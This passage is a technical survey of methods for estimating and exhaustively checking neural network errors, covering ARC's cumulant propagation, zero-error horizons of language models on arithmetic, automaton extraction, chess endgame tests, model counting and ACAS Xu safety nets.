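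The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set matching this performance as an open challenge, and said that success on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. To keep lucky guesses from counting, a method has to work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. Volunteers have since described the roles of more neurons, but largely by watching the network run. A mechanistic estimate has to derive such patterns from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) gave one researcher's view of the wider problem of using learned structure in estimates. He wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

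### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The goal is to calculate each output's average over all inputs for one particular set of weights.

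Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. It describes each distribution with a list of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how values vary together. Third-order cumulants capture lopsidedness, and higher orders capture finer details. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

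For example, let x1 and x2 be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are Gaussian with variance 2, so each neuron's average output is √2/√(2π), or about 0.564. The total of the two outputs, y, has mean 1.128 and variance 1.363, and these values are exact apart from rounding.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(y − 1). Its average depends on the whole distribution of y, which isn't Gaussian because y is never negative and has a long upper tail. Treating y as Gaussian gives an average of 0.533. Correcting for the third cumulant gives 0.523, and the true value is 0.526. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values instead of two. This usually brings the total much closer to a Gaussian, so a few cumulants are enough for a good estimate.

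In a network with n neurons per layer, each extra order of cumulants divides the squared error by about n, but also multiplies the computation by about n. Wu and colleagues reduced the computation by storing the larger tables in a compressed form. They proved that for a squared error of ε², their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, which makes it faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof applies only to networks of a fixed depth with polynomials in place of ReLU, and only when the required error is small enough.

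The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times more efficient, and in some cases more than 100. With eight layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised the code.

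The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value inside the network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples would take. With that many samples, an event with a probability of one in 570,000 will almost never appear, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. Their method had a typical error of under 30% for such events, and it beat the alternatives they tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower.

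### Deep networks

ARC's contest on the same problem has tested the method in deeper networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited anyone to improve on it. The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries were mostly variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey on the contest forum, lists approaches like cumulant propagation as "closed as a competitor". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep to give such approaches a better chance.

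The result means that we can infer little about networks with dozens of layers from the large gains at two and four layers, even when the weights are random. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method for deep networks may exist.

### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimators could beat sampling, not just match it. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, so that it eventually does at least slightly better than sampling. Unlike "mechanistic", a finite total has an exact definition, so researchers could have told AI systems to search for estimators with this property.

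In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An internal OpenAI model found it, and they confirmed it in the proof language Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and shows that the main version is very likely false. The researchers say it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, but they count it as slight evidence against both that principle and their wider programme.

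They had also found estimators with a finite total for several particular problems. One estimates the share of assignments that satisfy a random CNF formula, which is model counting in another form. However, a formula for a trained classifier's errors has much more structure than a random one.

### Trained weights and real inputs

A network with random weights has no task, so it has no accuracy to estimate. Cumulant propagation can be adapted to estimate a measure of error that depends only on the network's outputs, but accuracy also depends on the inputs, so estimating it may take more work. A more basic difficulty is that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the estimator advice about which ones matter and updating that advice at every training step, but it has no working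 algorithm for this.

FAR.AI's summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but worse than importance sampling, which needs no understanding of the weights. Importance sampling deliberately draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling.

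Another obstacle is that the compact proofs and the cumulant results both start from an exactly defined input distribution, but nobody can write down a formula for the questions people will ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes learning the distribution from samples and analysing only the network mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean. The method would estimate the mean from the samples, then calculate the network's average output for the resulting distribution. This can be more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples, but ARC had spent very little time on realistic cases by June 2026.

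Even a perfect method of analysis might not work from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. Someone could in principle scramble a network in the same way, and its weights would then not help anyone find a rare error. ARC plans to avoid this problem by following the whole training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

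## Can language models be tested on every input up to a given size?

Testers can check a language model on every input up to a given size if the task has an exact rule and its inputs can be ordered by size. For example, they can ask the model for every product up to 99 × 99, even though nobody could list every text it might receive. This works on a model of any size, including one that testers can reach only through a company's paid interface, whereas proofs from a model's weights cover only very small transformers.

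### The last size without an error

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, uses such tests to measure a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which the model answers every question correctly. The tester fixes the model, task and prompt, and has the model always pick its highest-scoring next token (a word or part of one) so that chance plays no part in its answers. The tester then asks every question of size 1, every question of size 2 and so on, until the model gets one wrong, and reports the horizon together with that first failure.

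For multiplication, size means the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means that the model got all 126² = 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right, and at least one of the next 253 wrong. Sato measured these horizons in January 2026 for the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Task | Size | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
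| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s even or odd? | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | Five opening brackets, then six closing ones | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours for a graph, with joined nodes in different colours | Number of nodes | 4 | Five nodes, with edges 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

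Anyone with access to the same version of the model can check a failure by asking it that one question, but confirming that no smaller input fails requires repeating the whole test.

A low base rate inflates accuracy but doesn't inflate the horizon in the same way. Only 64 of the 2,046 bracket strings with up to ten characters are balanced, so a program that always answers "no" is right on 96.9% of the strings. Its horizon is only 1, because it fails on the two-character string "()".

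Later models may do much better than GPT-5.2, but there seem to be no published horizons for them. The informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025) covers seven products, from 12 × 12 up to a product of two nine-digit numbers, and each model attempts each product five times. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. That is strong evidence of progress on large products, but seven products can't establish a horizon.

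### Equal accuracy, different horizons

Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The last column gives the lowest and highest horizons across five wordings of the prompt.

| Parameters | Errors | Accuracy | Horizon, main prompt | Horizon, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 55.0% | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,360 | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
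| 3 billion | 2,032 | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 668 | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 287 | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 140 | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 141 | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The two largest models have the same accuracy and almost the same number of errors, but their horizons on the main prompt are 33 and 42. The smallest model gets more than half of the products right, but its horizon is 0 because it gives 2 as the answer to 1 × 1.

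If the 32-billion model's 140 errors had fallen at random among the 9,801 products, the chance of a horizon of at least n would be about (1 − n²/9,801)^140, because every error would have to fall outside the n² products of numbers up to n. This chance is about 50% for n = 7, 24% for n = 10, 0.3% for n = 20, and roughly 1 in 15 million for the model's actual horizon of 33. The same calculation for the 72-billion model gives less than 1 in a trillion, so both models' errors must be concentrated among the larger numbers.

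Sato explains this as a shift from memory to calculation. A model that has memorised products from its training data will fail unpredictably, even on some small numbers. Once it has learned something like long multiplication, it will mostly fail where the calculation is hard, for example where there are many carries.

The kind of mistake the models make is one piece of evidence. The 32-billion-parameter model answers 1,006 to 34 × 29, which is 20 too high but has the correct last digit. Errors of exactly a multiple of 10, from 10 to 100, make up 58% of the smallest model's mistakes and 90% of the largest model's. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 is also off by exactly 100.

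The other evidence is weaker than it looks. Sato correlated each model's correctness on a product with how often that product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation falls from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. But when a model is almost always right, its correctness hardly varies, so it can't correlate strongly with anything. Ignoring ties, the highest possible correlation is about 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. As a share of that maximum, the correlation still falls, but much less steeply, from about 31% to 18%.

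A model whose mistakes follow a pattern isn't always more accurate. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on every product of numbers with one or two digits, and on samples of larger products. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. For the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the figure was only 69.5%, but that model was more accurate overall. Models from Meta and Google didn't show the pattern.

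### How much a horizon depends on the test

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a horizon of 26 with one prompt and 43 with another, although both ask for the same products. Its average horizon over the five prompts is slightly higher than the 32-billion model's. Sato accepts that a question within the horizon isn't guaranteed to be safe in another context, and recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest result for safety-critical work. By that rule, the three largest models have horizons of 26, 33 and 40.

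Sato argues that the horizon is more objective than accuracy because the tester doesn't choose a range. The 7-billion-parameter model can look nearly as accurate as the 72-billion one on a range of up to 20 × 20, while a range of up to 99 × 99 shows a large gap. However, the tester still chooses how to measure size. If size were the number of digits, every Qwen2.5 model from 1.5 billion parameters up would have a horizon of 1, and GPT-5.2 a horizon of 2.

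A single error can also determine the horizon. If a model with a horizon of 100 is modified and then gets one product of size 10 wrong, its horizon drops to 9, even if it is otherwise unchanged. Sato replies that an alarm should be sensitive. That is a good argument for using the horizon as a warning, but a weaker one for using it to rank models, since a ranking could then depend on one unusual mistake.

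The horizon also doesn't show how a model performs beyond it. GPT-5.2 got at least one of the 253 products of size 127 wrong, but it might have got one wrong or a hundred. Random sampling can estimate the error rate at each larger size without testing every input.

A model with a calculator might have an unlimited horizon for multiplication. Sato mostly tested models without tools, to measure what they can do by themselves. Tools don't remove every error, because a model may not use the calculator for a small product, or may mishandle the result.

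Letting a model write out its reasoning can change the result just as much. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on the equivalence class problem, in which the model must decide from a list of links whether two items belong to the same group. At size 144, DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong more than 90% of the time without written reasoning and about 1% of the time with it. Even a 1% error rate puts the horizon below 144. GPT-5.2 also made errors on the bracket problem with written reasoning. In January 2026, the "Thinking" version on OpenAI's website still often called the unbalanced string balanced.

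The amount of computation an exhaustive test needs depends on how fast the number of inputs grows. A language model normally writes an answer one token at a time, with a separate computation for each. A tester with access to the model's scores can check an answer in one computation by feeding in the question and the correct answer together, such as 28 × 43 and 1204. The scores show whether each token of the answer would have been the model's top choice after the text before it. If the model would have written "1,204" with a comma, this check would miss that its answer was correct, so the tester has to let it answer normally.

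Using this method and sharing some repeated work, Sato checked the 7-billion-parameter model on all 9,801 products in about 11 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, all 998,001 products up to 999 × 999 would take about 19 minutes. But the number of bit strings doubles with each extra bit, so checking all 30-bit strings at the same speed would take about two weeks.

### Searching for errors at any length

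Some classifiers take strings of any length as input, so no finite list can include every input. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found a way to search such classifiers for errors without going through the strings in order. They studied recurrent networks, which read a string one character at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each one.

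Their method builds a simpler machine that imitates the network. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and each character moves it from one state to another. It accepts or rejects a string according to the state in which it ends. An algorithm called L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, can construct an automaton by asking two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string. Running the network answers it.
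- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ, called a counterexample.

Equivalence queries are the difficult part, and Weiss and colleagues answer them only approximately. They group the network's internal states into a few clusters and treat each cluster as one state of a second automaton. They then explore this automaton alongside the one L\* proposed until they find a string on which the two disagree, and run the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L\* revises its proposal. If the second automaton is wrong, its clusters were too coarse, so they split one and start exploring again.

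In one experiment, a network learned to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. A random search found no counterexamples in 400 seconds, which is unsurprising because only about one in two million random strings of the 38 characters in use ends in ".net".

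The search revealed these errors because it also produced strings to compare with the specification. A counterexample shows only that the network differs from the proposed automaton, and the network may be right. The email network misclassified three of the seven strings that the search found for it. Testing the network on valid addresses with the @ sign deleted might have exposed the same weakness.

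Another network, trained to recognise balanced brackets with letters among them, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The search produced automata that could track brackets nested one level deep, then two, and so on up to eight. After about 11 seconds on the last step, it found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. No finite automaton can track brackets nested to every depth, so for this task the method can find errors but can never confirm that a network is perfect.

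For simpler languages, the method can recover the intended rule. It extracted the correct automaton from networks trained on all seven languages in a standard set of small languages, taking under two seconds for each. An exact algorithm can compare two automata on strings of every length, so anyone can fully check an extracted automaton against the specification. But the extraction itself is uncertain. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the network may differ from both automata even when the two agree on every string. In one of their experiments, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

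### Chess positions with known answers

Programs have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the result, with best play, of every chess position with up to seven pieces on the board. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to check Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that learned by playing against itself. Leela uses a neural network to suggest moves and a search to examine what could follow.

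They tested every distinct legal position in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, leaving out positions where the choice of move can't change the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. These are the results for four of the endgames, using the stronger of the two networks they tested:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with search |
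|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Over all nine endgames, the network alone made a mistake in 0.23% of the 20.7 million positions. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about 1 in 29,000. A random sample of 10,000 positions would measure the error rate without search reasonably well, but would have about a 70% chance of containing none of the mistakes made with search. If size is the number of pieces, the program with search has a horizon of 3 on these endgames.

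In queen against rook, the network alone made a mistake in 2% of drawn positions, which are only 3.4% of all positions, and in 0.15% of winning positions. More search usually helped, but not always. In one position, the network alone chose the winning move, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations switched to a move that only draws. From about 2,700 simulations, the program returned to the winning move.

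A language model can also write a small program or network that people can then check on every input. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model choose every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules of the games, without training. Six played perfectly from every reachable position, and the largest game had 104,399 such positions. A network can play perfectly without containing a compact rule. The one for Wythoff's game, in which players take counters from two piles, stores separate answers for about 89% of positions.

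Two more of the networks played chess endgames, and Garrido Merchán checked them against complete tables. The networks scored 84.9% and 100% on positions that a single move decides, but only 0.57% and 9.13% in full play against an opponent.

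## What does the count tell us when the specification is missing, wrong or gives every input equal weight?

Complete chess tables give the right result for every position they cover, and the three textbook conditions determine whether any given relation is a partial order. Any mistake in such a specification carries over into the count of disagreements, which also gives every input equal weight. For photographs and ordinary text, nobody has an exact specification to count against.

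### A tree judged by the wrong definition

Judging by the fall in its recall, the Connex tree in *QuantifyML* was probably trained on labels that required a full diagonal (729 relations) and then scored by a count that left the diagonal free (11,664 relations). Usman and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch. They single out the tree for having the lowest whole-space accuracy and F1, which its test scores didn't show.

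The tree's test scores fit a test set of 146 examples, a tenth of a balanced dataset built from the 729, with 73 true positives, 1 false positive and 72 true negatives. The whole input space has 11,664 positives, so a recall of 0.0625 means 729 true positives. A precision of 0.4219 then means that the tree accepts 1,728 strings. These whole-space counts also give the published accuracy of 0.8179.

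The table shows the same tree's scores under both definitions. We assume that the 729 true positives are the 729 relations with a full diagonal, and the perfect recall on the test set supports this assumption.

| | Diagonal free (used for the count) | Diagonal required (used for the labels) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 729 | 729 |
| False positives | 999 | 999 |
| False negatives | 10,935 | 0 |
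| True negatives | 52,873 | 63,808 |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Recall | 6.25% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

If we score the tree against the definition used in its training data, its F1 is three times that of the StrictOrder and NonStrictOrder trees, so it is no longer the worst of the group.

A simple rule produces exactly these counts. It requires a full diagonal, checks three of the six pairs of elements and ignores the other three, so it accepts 3^3 × 4^3 = 1,728 strings, including all 729. If the tree learned this rule, it learned the diagonal requirement perfectly, and the count includes 10,935 errors that result from applying that requirement.

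This is an inference from published figures. Usman and colleagues report that *QuantifyML* and MCML gave exactly matching results for the decision trees, which complicates the inference. The match makes an error in translating the tree unlikely, but both tools could have been given the same wrong specification. The earlier MCML study lists 14,348,907 connex relations on six elements, which is 3^15, so Usman and colleagues had required a full diagonal there. Checking the specification file behind the *QuantifyML* table would settle the question.

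A developer can catch this kind of error by running the specification on the labelled data before counting. About 17% of the relations that the stricter definition labels negative are positive under the looser one, so a random sample of 20 negatives would have a 97.5% chance of including at least one on which the two definitions disagree.

### Inputs that never occur

Even with the right specification, the error rate over the whole input space can differ greatly from the error rate in use. The hand-written rule that ignores transitivity is wrong on 510 of the 65,536 strings, or 0.78%. If the program that supplies its inputs produces only reflexive relations, all equally likely, the rule is wrong on 510 of 4,096, or 12.5%. If it produces only relations that are not reflexive, the rule is never wrong.

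Weighted model counting can account for some inputs being more likely than others. It gives each solution of a formula a weight and adds up the weights, whereas ordinary counting adds 1 for each solution. If each input's weight is its probability, the weighted count of the disagreements is the expected error rate.

Take the earlier three-bit task, in which the correct label is "yes" when at least two bits are 1. The example tree was wrong on 011 and 101. Suppose the bits are independent, so that the weight of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits:

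| Probability that x1, x2 and x3 are 1 | Weight of 011 | Weight of 101 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.8% |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.729 | 73.8% |

An exact counter needs few changes to weight inputs by their probability. When it branches on a bit, it multiplies the result from each branch by the probability of that bit value. A bit that appears in no remaining clause contributes a factor of 1 instead of 2, because the probabilities of its two values add up to 1. The counter still multiplies the results for independent parts of the formula.

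Real inputs rarely have independent bits. But if a program can generate realistic inputs from fair coin flips, the flips can replace the input bits in the formula. For example, a bit that is 1 three quarters of the time can be generated as the OR of two flips. An ordinary counter can then count the sequences of flips that lead to an error. Finding a program that generates the right distribution is hard. For photographs, it would have to be a learned model with errors of its own.

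An unweighted count also bounds the error rate under other distributions. If no input is more than c times as likely as it would be under equal weights, the error rate is at most c times the whole-space rate. With only reflexive relations, c is 16, and 16 × 0.78% is the 12.5% above. This bound is useful for small input spaces, but camera images are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that c is far too large for the bound to be useful there.

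Weighting inputs by frequency can also understate dangerous errors. An attacker chooses the inputs, so an error that would never come up by chance can still do damage. Rare errors can be dangerous without an attacker too. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, advises "clear of conflict" in most situations because the other aircraft is far away. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that neural networks trained to imitate the system's original tables of advice match them on only about 57% to 70% of the states that need an avoidance manoeuvre. An average over all states can hide these errors, and weighting by frequency would make those states count for even less. A developer can instead weight each input by the harm an error there would cause, or report the dangerous region separately.

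### Asking only that the label stay the same

For photographs, researchers most often replace the missing specification with local robustness around images whose labels they know.

Usman and colleagues tested a decision tree that labelled 83.64% of handwritten test digits correctly. They picked one image of each digit, considered every image that differs from it by at most one brightness step per pixel, and counted how many the tree labelled correctly. A person couldn't see the difference between these images, but the tree gave the right label to only 25% of those around the chosen 2. One possible explanation is that the right label depended on two blank pixels both staying blank, since each blank pixel stays at 0 in half of these images and rises to 1 in the other half. A random sample of 10,000 gave 25.3%, so sampling would have been enough to find this failure.

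A classifier can be locally robust around an input it labels wrongly. One that always answers "no", for example, is perfectly robust around every input. Requiring the label to stay the same after a small change can also be wrong, because such a change sometimes alters the correct label. In the partial-order task, changing the fourth bit of the string for "less than or equal to" turns a partial order into a relation that isn't one, so a perfect classifier would fail the robustness check.

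The same thing happens with images. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines the counterexamples that the verifier α,β-CROWN finds. In one, the verifier altered a handwritten 0 until the network classified it as a 6, but the altered image does look like a 6. For one digit network, with changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, the verifier found 695 counterexamples. For 48 of them, at least three of nine other networks gave the same label, so the paper counts the answer as reasonable.

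The researchers then checked all 695 by hand. They rejected 13 of the 48 answers the panel had judged reasonable and accepted 44 of the rest, leaving 79 reasonable answers, or 11.4%. (The paper reports 12.86%, but it also reports 88.63% for the genuine errors, and the two add up to 101.49%.) For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the share was 5.7%.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser requirement, which lets the network give any label that the panel considers possible for the original image. This reduced the share of questionable counterexamples to 3.2%, but the number of images around which the verifier could prove robustness rose only from 294 to 307, out of about 1,000. For most of the others, the verifier found an error that a person would also call an error.

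### Rules for part of the input space

Another substitute is a set of partial rules, like the safety properties for ACAS Xu, each of which restricts the advice in one region. A classifier can obey a partial rule everywhere and still be mostly wrong. For partial orders, a sensible rule is "Never accept a relation with a 0 on the diagonal." A program that checks only the diagonal never breaks this rule, yet about 95% of the relations it accepts are not partial orders.

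People also find it hard to write rules that cover much. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that predicts the data rate of a mobile connection from its last four values. The human-written rules dealt with series that rise, fall or stay level. Under one rule, 0, 2, 4, 6 should be followed by 8. These rules applied to about 41% of the data and were right on 89.6% of those cases. For two other tasks, with 78 and 4,096 input values, the experts couldn't write any rules.

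Jin and colleagues generate rules from data by training a decision tree on labelled examples and turning each leaf into a rule of the form "if the input falls in this box, the output must lie in this range". On the data-rate task, the generated rules applied to nearly every example but were right on only 71.9% of them, so a network that breaks such a rule may well be correct. The rules can still help reveal odd behaviour. In one violation, the network predicted a sharp drop for a steadily rising series.

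The statistical guarantee on each generated rule is weaker than it sounds because it measures the rule's contradictions as a share of the whole dataset, not of the examples in the rule's own box. A rule that covers 0.1% of the data can't have an error rate above 0.1% by this measure, even if every example in its box contradicts it. The guarantee also includes an allowance for sampling error, which is 0.55 percentage points for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence. This helps explain how every generated rule could pass the study's check of the guarantees even though more than a quarter of the covered examples broke the rules.

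The calculation also assumes the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but the program builds and certifies its rules on the same examples.

### Counting the differences between two models

A rule taken from a decision tree's leaf is part of a learned model, so checking a network against a full set of these rules amounts to comparing two models. MCML, by Usman and colleagues, includes a method called Diff_MC that compares two decision trees directly, without a specification. If τ1 and τ2 describe the inputs that the two trees accept, Diff_MC counts the solutions of τ1 ∧ ¬τ2 and of ¬τ1 ∧ τ2, adds them, and divides by the number of possible inputs.

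When two yes/no classifiers differ on an input, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of differences therefore can't exceed their combined number of errors. If they differ on 2% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 1% or more, but we can't tell which from the count.

Two trees for PartialOrder differed on 0.32% of all inputs, and Usman and colleagues describe differences of this size as close to 0. The difference is this small because both trees reject almost every input. They differ on about 43% of the inputs that at least one of them accepts, but those inputs make up only about 0.74% of the total. The base-rate problem therefore affects agreement as well as accuracy. For rare properties, it is much more informative to report how often the models differ on the inputs that at least one of them accepts.

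Agreement also doesn't establish that either model is right. Two decision trees for the Injective property agreed on every relation over eight elements. Both accepted about 7.21 × 10^16 relations, but only 16,777,216 relations have the property, so at most one in 4.3 billion of those acceptances could be correct. Two models trained on similar data can easily make the same mistakes, just as separate teams of programmers can.

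### When a table is the specification

Comparing two models works better if one of them is right by definition. ACAS Xu began as lookup tables that score each possible piece of advice for millions of situations, and these tables are part of the system's standard. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues therefore treat the tables' advice as the requirement for any replacement. They wanted a replacement because the tables need about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

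A neural network takes far less memory than the table, but it also gives advice for states between the table's entries, so there is no finite list of answers to compare. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) suggests rounding the inputs to a grid that includes the table's own points before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on every one. Rounding loses some precision, since all states that round to the same point get the same advice.

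Damour and colleagues kept the continuous inputs and added a fallback, which they call a safety net:

1. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. For each box, a verifier works out which advice the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. The box passes if the table gives each of those pieces of advice at one or more of the corners.
4. The system stores the boxes that fail, along with their table entries. In flight, a small program uses the table inside those boxes and the network everywhere else.

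A count of disagreements would only measure how often the network departs from the table. This method finds where it might do so and removes the effect. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, there were 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier based on output bounds settled most of them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took two to three days for the rest. About 40,000 boxes (13%) failed for the original networks, estimated from the 974 kilobytes they took up at 24 bytes each. For the researchers' own networks, the failing boxes took up about 4 kilobytes, so there were about 170.

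The fallback makes sense here because the list of failures is tiny compared with the table. It would be pointless for partial orders on four elements, because correcting the NonStrictOrder tree would require storing its 1,829 false positives. A list of the 219 partial orders would be shorter and would replace the tree entirely.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that exact agreement between such a hybrid and the table amounts to exhaustive verification, because the table is the formal specification. That depends on how much of the table the check covers. The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as Damour and colleagues checked. Their two-day check would take more than 600 years on the same hardware if solver time grew in proportion. They argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case, and that slower aircraft get similar advice.

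The check also doesn't require exact agreement at inputs between the table's entries. If the corners of a box have different advice, the network may give the advice from any corner. Comparing the network with the table also can't show that the table prevents collisions. Damour and colleagues planned separate tests in simulated encounters, partly because conforming to the standard's data might not be enough.

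### Checking one answer at a time

For some tasks, a program can check an individual answer even though checking the model on every input would be impractical. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to justify each answer to a fixed checking program, called the verifier.

Suppose, for example, that a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18. It answers 6 and adds that 6 = 18 − 12. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide 18 − 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier would reject an answer of 3 from any model, because the model would have to write 3 as a multiple of 12 plus a multiple of 18, and every such sum is a multiple of 6.

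This protection against wrong answers is called soundness, and it covers every input and every possible model. In some systems the verifier makes random choices, which leaves a small chance that it accepts a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the model's success at convincing the verifier has no such guarantee, and that researchers measure it only over an input distribution. A model with an excellent average could still fail to prove anything about the input a user cares about. But the user would know that the proof had failed, whereas an ordinary classifier's wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

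The verifier takes the place of the specification, and somebody has to write it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers and proof systems. Writing a verifier is worthwhile when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It gains nothing for partial orders on four elements, because the specification is already a fast program.

### Specifications for general AI systems

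Nobody has a formula for the right response to every message a chatbot might receive, and Kawamoto's panda example suggests that we lack one even for much simpler judgments. Researchers disagree about what to do without one.

A language model can act as the verifier without a formal definition of a good answer, and an argument broken into small steps may be easier to check than to produce. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses this design but gives up the formal guarantee, because a language model near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. It tests only whether the verifier's decisions separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice, so its results depend on the test inputs, as in ordinary testing.

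People have similar limits. In earlier work, Zhang and Sedoc proved guarantees for a human who questions a language model, but they assumed that the human could confirm valid answers and find errors before getting tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls this human verifier idealised and notes that the proof also requires independent rounds of questioning.

Jin and colleagues are more hopeful about obtaining specifications from data, but their results get worse on the largest task, which has 4,096 input values. The generated rules applied to every example in that task but were right on only 43% of them. The task is still far simpler than open-ended conversation because it has so few inputs and a fixed set of labels.

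It is still practical to check some parts of a general system's work against an exact specification. For example, we can compare a chatbot's arithmetic with a calculator's, and a collision-avoidance tool it uses with a table of correct outputs. These checks can't show whether the chatbot's summary of a news story was fair.
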